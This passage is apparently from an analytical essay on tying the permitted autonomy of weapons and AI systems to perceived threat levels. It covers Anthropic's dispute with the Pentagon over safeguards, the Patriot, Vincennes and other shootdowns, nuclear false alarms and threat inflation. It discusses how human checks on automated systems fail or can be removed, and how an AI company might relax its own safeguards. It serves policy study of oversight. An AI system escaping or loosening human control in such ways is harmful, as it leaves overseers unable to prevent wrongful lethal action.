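A supplier can also restrict what its AI system does in a weapon, whatever the armed forces would permit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

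Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without supervision. It also had reason to want this limit in its contract, the only place where the limit did not depend on how urgent the Pentagon judged its needs to be. American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, so a promise to use a model only lawfully still allows its use in such weapons.

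The government's case is about who should hold that power. In the June memorandum, the White House insisted that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and that the supply of such systems must not fail during a conflict. This is a serious point, because a company's executives answer to no voters and may not know what a unit is facing, and a limit that seemed wise in peacetime might lead to deaths in a raid. But the argument is stronger against a supplier that could switch off a system during a war than against one that states beforehand what it will not sell, since the Pentagon can then buy from someone else.

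The memorandum extended the government's position to all suppliers. It names no company, but it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy. Agencies may grant exceptions, for example for an operational need, but each can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. By contrast, a waiver that frees an autonomous weapon from senior review has no time limit.

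### Automatic response in computer networks

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it doesn't require senior review of a program that defends or attacks a network. In civilian network defence, people can give a system more freedom when they are under attack. For example, Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, gives its customers an "Under Attack" mode. Normally most visitors go straight to the site. If the owner believes that someone is flooding it with junk requests, he can turn the mode on, and the filter then makes every visitor's browser pass an automatic test. The filter turns away visitors whose browsers fail, without needing a person's approval.

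The arrangement has the same parts as the harbour's. The owner's belief that an attack is under way is the threat signal, the mode lets the filter stop far more traffic by itself, and the reset is when he turns it off. He needs no approval or particular evidence to use the mode, though a sudden rush of real customers can look much like an attack.

He can change the setting back almost at once, and a customer whom the filter turned away at noon can return at one. The consequences are harder to reverse. Programs that fetch data from the site often cannot pass a test designed for browsers, so a pharmacy's automatic orders might fail all afternoon, and switching the mode off in the evening would not deliver the missed medicine. The harm grows the longer the block lasts, so a quick reset helps more here than it would with a gun, which can do its worst harm with a single shot.

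A network program can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a weapon would need, because its actions can be reversed. But attackers can exploit that lower threshold. Someone who wants to keep customers away from an online shop may not have to break in if a burst of suspicious traffic will lead the owner to block those customers. Gallego similarly worries that enemies could provoke an autonomous weapon into an accident.

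### The argument over speed

The military justifies moving fast by pointing to a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases, some of which reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed up for long periods. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote in a memo obtained by Vincent (*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). Vincent also reports that when Hegseth issued an earlier version of the memo, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force contrasted a slow bureaucracy with a fast-moving threat.

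This is a persuasive argument for faster buying. A base that waits two years for a jammer has no protection in the meantime, and cheap drones change faster than a purchasing office can write a contract. The same argument gives much weaker support for loosening permission to fire. Many of the reported flights raised fears of surveillance, and an officer usually has longer to think about a drone that is taking photographs than about one that is diving at a fuel tank. Hegseth also called small drones "the defining threat of our time". If the threat level is based on that description, there is no set date for lowering it.

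At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI now finds and recommends targets so quickly that people have less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about software that advises people whom to attack, as well as weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

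If a program sends an officer who approves strikes six proposed targets an hour, he has ten minutes for each, enough to look at a second image or telephone someone who knows the area. If a faster program sends 600, he has six seconds. The rule still requires his approval, but he can do little more than agree. The armed forces would do better to limit how many targets the program may send him than to drop his approval as useless, as a supporter of speed might propose. With ten minutes, he can catch mistakes that he would miss in six seconds.

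## What happened when weapons ran at looser settings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries stopped eight Iraqi ballistic missiles, and probably a ninth. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. A person apparently approved the shot that hit the first aircraft. Commanders had tightened the launch rules before the second was shot down, and the way they did so probably contributed to the accident.

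### How Patriot came to fire by itself

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles whose computer ran most of the battle once someone had authorised it to start. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's inquiry into the human causes of the 2003 shootdowns. He considered heavy automation reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but Patriot covers lower and busier airspace, where a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

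In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched the system to automatic against Iraq's Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Stories of close calls with friendly aircraft circulated afterwards, but the batteries hit none. Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. It kept relying on the automatic mode while cutting the training and experience of the people who supervised it.

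### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew saw a symbol showing one coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's identity and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

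The inquiry found fault with nearly every step before the launch. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, so a jet coming in to land could meet them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit warnings did not cover every such failure. Coalition aircraft could answer a query in an encrypted code or a simpler unencrypted one, but this battery did not have the unencrypted codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power could not have answered in either code.

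The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that they had no second way to identify the plane. The British investigators call this "autonomous" operation, using the word in its air-defence sense of a unit cut off from its headquarters.

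In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report from the think tank CNAS, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. The British summary is consistent with this, since it describes the crew launching the missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* places more of the blame on the machine, arguing that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that a person had to approve the shot.

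A stricter weapons control status would not have helped either. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot was not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft in this war. It did have a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles, so the crew could have fired even under weapons hold.

The British investigators believed that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence,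 and nobody faced discipline.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted its command post, where the staff made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that operators at all three places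 became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

The operators gave the reports too much weight. *Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars work close together and follow the same aircraft, their pulses can create a false ballistic missile track. Two batteries tracking the same jet could therefore make the same error for the same reason. A report from a different kind of sensor, or from an air controller who knew where White was, would have been better evidence than one from a second Patriot.

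The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor carried its own radar to find the target in the last moments. There was no missile, and the radar found the F/A-18 instead. White saw the launches and tried to evade, but he had less than ten seconds.

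Other accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. *The Washington Post* reported that the command post had ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted NBC News story, quotes a narrower sentence from Central Command's summary, which describes an order to bring the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles launched, and adds that staff broke the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording supports Hawley. But Brookings cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, which found that an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it. Scharre's book *Army of None* likewise places people "in the loop" in both shootdowns and faults them for not questioning the automation enough.

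Hawley's account is probably the best guide, because it is the most detailed and his team had read documents from the official boards of inquiry. If he is right, nobody knowingly chose to launch. Commanders had tried to add a human decision by controlling the launchers' readiness, but the automation mode determined whether a person had to approve a shot. As a result, a director who wanted only to prepare the launchers had to give the same order as one who wanted to fire.

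An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, when the board thought he had enough information to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight, and Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. That protected pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before controllers can approve a shot. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the new rule was never tested in the war.

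### What the 18% fratricide rate measures

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. People usually quote the share against friendly aircraft, which is 18%.

Ding puts the fratricide rate at 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements. The third incident came two days after the Tornado was shot down. The pilot of an American F-16, thinking an enemy radar had targeted him, fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. This was fratricide too, and it shows how little pilots trusted the Patriots, whose radars often locked on to them. But the battery did not fire, so 18% is the better measure of Patriot's own mistakes.

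The figure is the share of engagements that were wrong, which is very different from a pilot's chance of being shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights) in the first 30 days, so two losses is about one per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to hit someone.

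Much of the 18% fratricide rate reflects how few real targets there were. If 200 Iraqi missiles instead of nine had threatened the areas that the Patriots defended, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 1%, although each pilot would have been in just as much danger from the Patriots. The sample is also tiny. Even if the 11 engagements were independent trials, two errors would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

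The figure also doesn't show how many more friendly aircraft were hit because of automation. That would require knowing how many the same crews would have hit if they had approved every shot themselves. In at least one of the two shootdowns, the crew seems to have approved the shot.

### A protocol for a different war

The Defense Science Board blamed the way the Army ran Patriot. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In the actual war, nine missile engagements were scattered among 41,000 friendly sorties, a ratio the board put at 4,000 to one. The Army had set Patriot's autonomy for a much higher share of hostile contacts than it met.

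This is the clearest official finding against a looser setting in the Patriot record. It concerns the operator's role as well as the switch that lets a launcher fire. The Patriot operator who engaged the Tornado had a veto but had learned to defer to the computer, so his review added little. The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It also listed two other main failures: the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly", and batteries received too little data from other radars.

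The Army's own board of inquiry concentrated on the crews, calling the system "too lethal" for them given their limited training and criticising that training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Hawley's team found that the problem had begun much earlier, when operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The Army had neither fully fixed the fault nor taught operators about it. Units also put inexperienced people in key posts. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

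Scharre and Ding disagree about whether accidents like these can be prevented. Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable over time when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. On this view, better engineering makes wrong engagements rarer but never eliminates them, so commanders should also limit how often and how long they use the looser setting. Ding replies that the Army and its contractors knew about many of the faults years before the shootdowns. The identification system had performed badly in training exercises, but nobody had found a lasting fix.

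Ding has the better case on the Tornado. Narrower criteria, a transponder that warned of its own failure or a working link to headquarters might each have prevented the loss, and none required anyone to foresee strange interactions. The false missile track in the F/A-18 case looks more like a normal accident, since it arose from several radars operating together. But the ambiguous launcher order in that case was an ordinary design fault that a realistic rehearsal could have exposed. After the war, one of the Army's lead investigators told Hawley that he had predicted everything that went wrong in his 1992 working paper on the dangers of automated command.

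### The Stark and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Less than fourteen months earlier, Iraqi missiles had hit the Stark, whose crew failed to fire on the attacker.

The Stark disaster probably made the Vincennes disaster more likely. After the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules making clear that they did not have to wait to be shot at. They also knew what had happened to a crew that hesitated. It is less clear how much this influenced the Vincennes's crew. Her officers had reports of a fighter descending towards the ship, and a captain who believed those reports could have claimed self-defence under the older rules too.

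The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies targets. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) established this mismatch, as Ding recounts, and official inquiries named human error under stress as the main cause.

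Ding argues that the system's design made that error easy. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on a scratch pad, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, had argued for such an indicator to the point of shouting at his boss, but did not get it. Some of the crew may have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude.

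Another possible explanation, from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway, is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, a sailor who asked about the old number would have received an accurate altitude for the wrong plane. The explanations are still disputed, but none of them requires the weapon to have fired by itself. Aegis could automate much of the firing sequence, but people decided to fire, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

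Telling crews to shoot sooner makes it less likely that a ship will be hit as the Stark was, but more likely that a crew will shoot down an airliner as the Vincennes did. A display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing would have helped protect airliners without requiring crews to wait longer before firing. The official report on the Vincennes did little to draw attention to this design problem. By Ding's count, it mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that built the system.

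### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had left its civilian airspace open. By Iran's account, the crew had not realigned their radar properly after moving the launcher, and they mistook the airliner for an incoming missile. Iran said they fired without the required approval because they could not reach their command. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, considered this account incomplete.

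*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air defence, examines the case alongside the Vincennes and Patriot. If Iran's account is right, the rule was strict and the crew broke it, so the case is weak evidence against loosening permissions. It does show that requiring approval may fail when the threat seems high and no one answers the radio. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner whatever the crew believed.

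### Shootdowns since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and nearly hit a second. Only hours earlier, the ships had launched their first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ships were in real danger and shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to the Navy findings reported in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

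The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for another cruise missile. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed the first sign of the error, friendly-aircraft markings on what others had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy relieved the ship's captain the following month. The investigation found many causes, some of them systemic. The published accounts describe a mistaken identification, not a weapon that fired without a person's decision.

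Less is known about the losses of 2026. In March, during the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* links the incident to the debate over weapons that act without human input. That is a reason to investigate automation's role, but it is not evidence that automation was the cause. Investigators would have to explain who or what fired, why the jets looked hostile and whether anyone approved the shots. The risk from the enemy was also serious, and one of the pilots was shot down again about a month later, this time over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

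On 4 December, another American aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Central Command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting" after several Iranian drone and missile threats (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The full investigation continues, and the preliminary statement does not mention an automatic weapon or a change in the rules for firing. The Pentagon has stopped using the term "friendly fire" and will call such cases "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), so anyone counting them in future will have to search for both terms.

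All of these mistakes happened during or soon after enemy attacks. Alarm may well make crews err, but crews also fire far more often during an attack, and more friendly aircraft are usually in the air, so mistakes would cluster around attacks even if each decision were as good as in quiet times. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need to know how many friendly aircraft the same crews correctly left alone.

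### Counting the successes

A fair judgement of looser settings has to include the attacks they stopped. Patriot engaged missiles nine times in 2003, with no resulting damage or deaths. In 1991, a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. One similar hit in 2003 would have killed about nine times as many people as the two shootdowns together. The Dhahran failure came from a software timing error that grew when operators left the computer running for long periods, so it shows how much harm a missed missile can do but not how much harm a human check causes.

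The number of missiles stopped does not show how much automation contributed, because crews approving each shot might have stopped some of them anyway. Hawley thinks that direct human control of such engagements is impractical and that a large salvo would overwhelm people. The Defense Science Board described Iraq's missiles in 2003 as relatively slow but somewhat demanding because of their short range. On this evidence, automatic fire against ballistic missiles was probably worth having. The case for using it against aircraft is weak, because Hawley's early studies had already found the automatic mode unsuitable for them.

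Wartime claims of success also need checking. After the 1991 war, the military and Patriot's manufacturer claimed that the system had stopped as many as 80% of its targets. Congress's auditors later found that it had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to the reposted NBC story. The 2003 figures are firmer because other sensors observed eight of the nine interceptions.

Disasters are overrepresented in the record because nobody convenes an inquiry when an automatic battery correctly ignores a thousand friendly aircraft. This makes automation look worse than it is, and so does leaving out the mistakes people make without it. New Lines cites estimates that friendly fire may cause up to a fifth of wartime casualties. But near misses are missing from the record too, which has the opposite effect. The close calls of 1991 survive mainly as anecdotes, and if a crew doesn't fire,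 it's possible that nobody finds out their computer classed an airliner as a missile. Armed forces could correct for both gaps by recording every false classification, whether or not a shot followed.

Of the seven mistaken shootdowns described here, only that of the F/A-18 in 2003 has a detailed account of a weapon firing because someone had left it on automatic, and that account is disputed. People approved or ordered the shots at the Tornado and Flight 655. These incidents better support a narrower conclusion, that human approval offers little protection when the person relies on the same wrong information as the machine or has only a minute to question it.

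Two of the remedies would have made the Tornado safer without delaying any shot at a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry called for criteria that matched Iraq's actual weapons.

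## How a threat comes to be judged higher than it is

The Patriot crews of 2003 misjudged one aircraft at a time, but a government can misjudge a whole attack or another country's whole arsenal. One such error may loosen the limits on autonomy for every weapon under its command. The estimate may be too high because equipment failed or somebody misread it, because people who benefit from alarm exaggerated the threat, or because an enemy set out to inflate it. Checking against a second radar can expose a computer fault, but it won't reveal that an agency left out evidence that contradicts its case.

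### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet raid. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the flying command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president on board. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false warning came from software that simulated an attack to test the computers and had entered the live display, but nobody could reproduce the exact fault. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape.

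The alarm went no further because other instruments contradicted it. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), a White House aide, passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and detected none. The satellites that look for the heat of a launch had also detected nothing. Officers noticed such anomalies within a minute, and an emergency conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time to that judgment as eight minutes.

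*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began turning some of the zeros into twos. At about 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but their duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The command posts soon realised that their displays disagreed and that the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, while the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing.

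By one account, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from phoning the president when an aide called to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the aide's call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

On 26 September 1983, a satellite reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, then four more. The alerts went automatically to the Soviet General Staff, but Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. He called it a false alarm. The satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as a launch, and a program meant to filter out such errors had missed it, RFE/RL reports.

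Petrov later spoke of a gut feeling. He also reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. This reasoning was sensible, but it was weaker protection than a second sensor, because an attacker who knew how Soviet officers reasoned could have launched just five missiles first.

The American cases reassured Brown and the two senators because people had caught the machines' mistakes. But according to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that nervous officials might have launched the bombers if the same alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

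### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it put the first satellite into orbit. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more such missiles than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) compares the forecasts in a 1960 intelligence estimate. The Air Force expected 35 Soviet missiles by mid-1960 and about 200 by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected only a few by the first date and about 50 by the second. The CIA's forecast fell in between.

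Every forecast was too high. The Soviet missile was so unwieldy that the military deployed it at only one operational site, with four launchers according to most later counts. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably by 1959.

The Air Force stood to gain most from a high estimate of Soviet missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan explains the reasoning in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. More Soviet missiles meant more targets to hit and heavier American losses in a surprise attack, so the United States would need more bombers and missiles of its own. When photographs failed to show the Soviet missiles, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command suggested that they were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that pictures of empty fields could not disprove.

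This doesn't show that the Air Force lied. Bird and Bird think the services reported their real convictions. The Army and Navy also had a motive for their lower and more accurate forecasts, since they competed with the Air Force for money. Better evidence settled the matter. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights, and by September 1961 the official estimate had dropped sharply.

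### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, after a second destroyer had joined the Maddox, American listeners ashore intercepted an order for three boats to prepare for military operations and warned of another attack that night. Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, notes in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the order named no target. The Vietnamese phrase for "military operations" could also mean a long voyage. The North Vietnamese navy was actually salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

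That evening the destroyers' radars showed contacts that appeared from all directions and vanished. For about three hours the ships fired hundreds of shells and swerved to avoid more than 20 reported torpedoes. Pilots overhead saw no boats. The sonar operators were probably hearing their own ships' propellers, because the sound bounced off the rudders in sharp turns, so each swerve to avoid a reported torpedo could produce another report.

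The officer in command, Captain John Herrick, soon had doubts. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) quotes his message suggesting a "complete evaluation before any further action". The Pacific commander, Admiral Grant Sharp, advised Washington to hold any strike until it knew what had happened. But President Johnson had already approved one, within three hours of the supposed battle. Officials then mistook a newly intercepted North Vietnamese message about the fight of 2 August for a report of that battle, and concluded that the attack was real. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day, and on 7 August Congress authorised the president to "take all necessary measures" against further attacks.

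Historians still dispute how much of this was deliberate. Hanyok found that NSA staff had left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their reports. He thinks they wanted to support the Navy's account but does not call it a conspiracy. In a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the NSA's policy director accepts that there was no attack but denies that anyone skewed the intelligence, and argues that officials heard about the analysts' doubts. The U.S. Naval Institute goes further than Hanyok and accuses Defense Secretary Robert McNamara of distorting the evidence.

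The sailors probably made an honest mistake, and officials in Washington had little incentive to look for it. Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who called him soft, and the resolution gave him the broad authority to use force in Vietnam that he wanted.

### Boasts and decoys

Soviet leaders encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. That June, a CIA paper on such statements accepted his claim as fact, according to an agency history that Bird and Bird reprint. Two years later Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was passing secrets to the West, reported that senior generals considered the boasts a bluff.

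Meanwhile, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It's impossible to say how much of that spending the boasts caused, because the missile test and the satellite were real. The boasts probably did the Soviet Union more harm than good, since it ended up facing a larger American force.

On a battlefield, deception can work within minutes. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, American forces sent drones towards Baghdad that resembled attacking aircraft on radar. Iraqi batteries switched on their radars and fired at the drones, which wasted missiles and revealed the radars' positions to American aircraft carrying anti-radiation missiles. The Iraqis were right that a raid had begun, but they could not tell the drones from the attacking aircraft.

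### Why estimates lean upwards

An officer who misses an attack may be responsible for thousands of deaths, while one who raises a false alarm usually only has to explain the mistake. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to the National Security Archive (2018). That order gave officers good reason to report every suspicious sign and little reason to look for an innocent explanation. Petrov felt the same pressure. The National Security Archive quotes him as certain that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

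In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which was not meant to deceive anyone. The Soviet Union responded by putting fighter-bombers with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany, according to Jones and Hoffman in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

It is reasonable for a warning to err on the high side when the response is minor and easy to undo. Hart and Goldwater defend the order to start the bombers' engines because the crews could shut them down again and a real attack would have left only minutes to escape. Erring on the high side is much less reasonable when the same warning also lets a weapon fire without approval. Even minor precautions carry some risk, because the other side may detect them. After the 1980 alarms, an American official could not assure reporters that Soviet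 officers would never respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction.

Secrecy makes high estimates hard to challenge. Senator Stuart Symington, the leading critic of the supposed missile gap, had access only to the Air Force's figures. President Eisenhower knew those figures were too high, partly because of the U-2 flights, but would not tell Symington about the flights. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles. They tested their conclusions against what they thought were low figures of 150 or 250, without knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

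Whoever judges the threat may also gain from a high estimate. The Air Force would have operated most of the new missiles, and a harbour commander who declares level red no longer has to justify each shot. An AI company that estimates how close its rivals are has a similar conflict of interest if it could relax its own safeguards when a rival is close.

### Threat inflation and missed attacks

Scholars use the term "threat inflation" for claims of danger that go well beyond the evidence. They argue that the pressures on threat estimates mostly push towards alarm, so the errors don't cancel out. Kaplan finds several such pressures behind the missile gap. The services wanted larger budgets, some officials wanted a more aggressive foreign policy, and Eisenhower's opponents wanted an issue to use against him. If this is right, a commander should discount reports of rising danger, especially from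 people who benefit when he believes them.

Critics reply that governments also underestimate threats, sometimes disastrously. On 7 December 1941, Army radar operators in Hawaii detected Japanese aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor. The officer they telephoned assumed that the planes were American bombers due from California and told them not to worry. The attack killed more than 2,400 Americans. Israeli intelligence had a version of Hamas's plan for over a year before the October 2023 attack, which killed about 1,200 people, but senior officers doubted that Hamas could carry it out.

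These cases show that threat estimates can also be too low, and that habitually discounting warnings can be deadly. But they give little support to threat-conditioned autonomy. In both cases the officers in charge judged the danger low, so a permission schedule tied to their judgement would have stayed at its strictest setting until the attack began. Fighters on patrol over Hawaii, or more troops on the Gaza border, would have helped even though the forecast was wrong.

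Counting false alarms does not settle whether a threat was exaggerated either. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four of the conferences led to a higher-level assessment, and none of the detections turned out to be an attack. When attacks are this rare, any sensitive system will produce far more false alarms than real ones, even if nobody exaggerates. Errors are stronger evidence of exaggeration when they match somebody's interests, as the order of the 1960 forecasts did.

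### When an enemy can raise the level

An enemy who causes a false alarm makes the defenders lose some sleep and use up fuel and perhaps ammunition. If an AI system's permitted autonomy rises with the perceived threat, he can also use a false alarm to remove a human check at a time he chooses.

An enemy who learns that the harbour goes to red whenever a drone hits a port on that coast could fly one cheap drone into an empty pier and then do nothing. For the next three days, the harbour gun can fire without approval while fishing boats' drones, inspection drones and perhaps an ally's helicopter pass in front of it. At the error rates assumed earlier, the attack would cause about 60 extra wrong engagements for every 4,000 harmless contacts, and the defenders would get the blame.

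The enemy could also save the real attack until the gun had used up its ammunition, or repeat the trick until the commander stopped believing reports and ignored a true one. Keeping the schedule secret helps only a little, because the enemy can watch what happens in the harbour after each incident.

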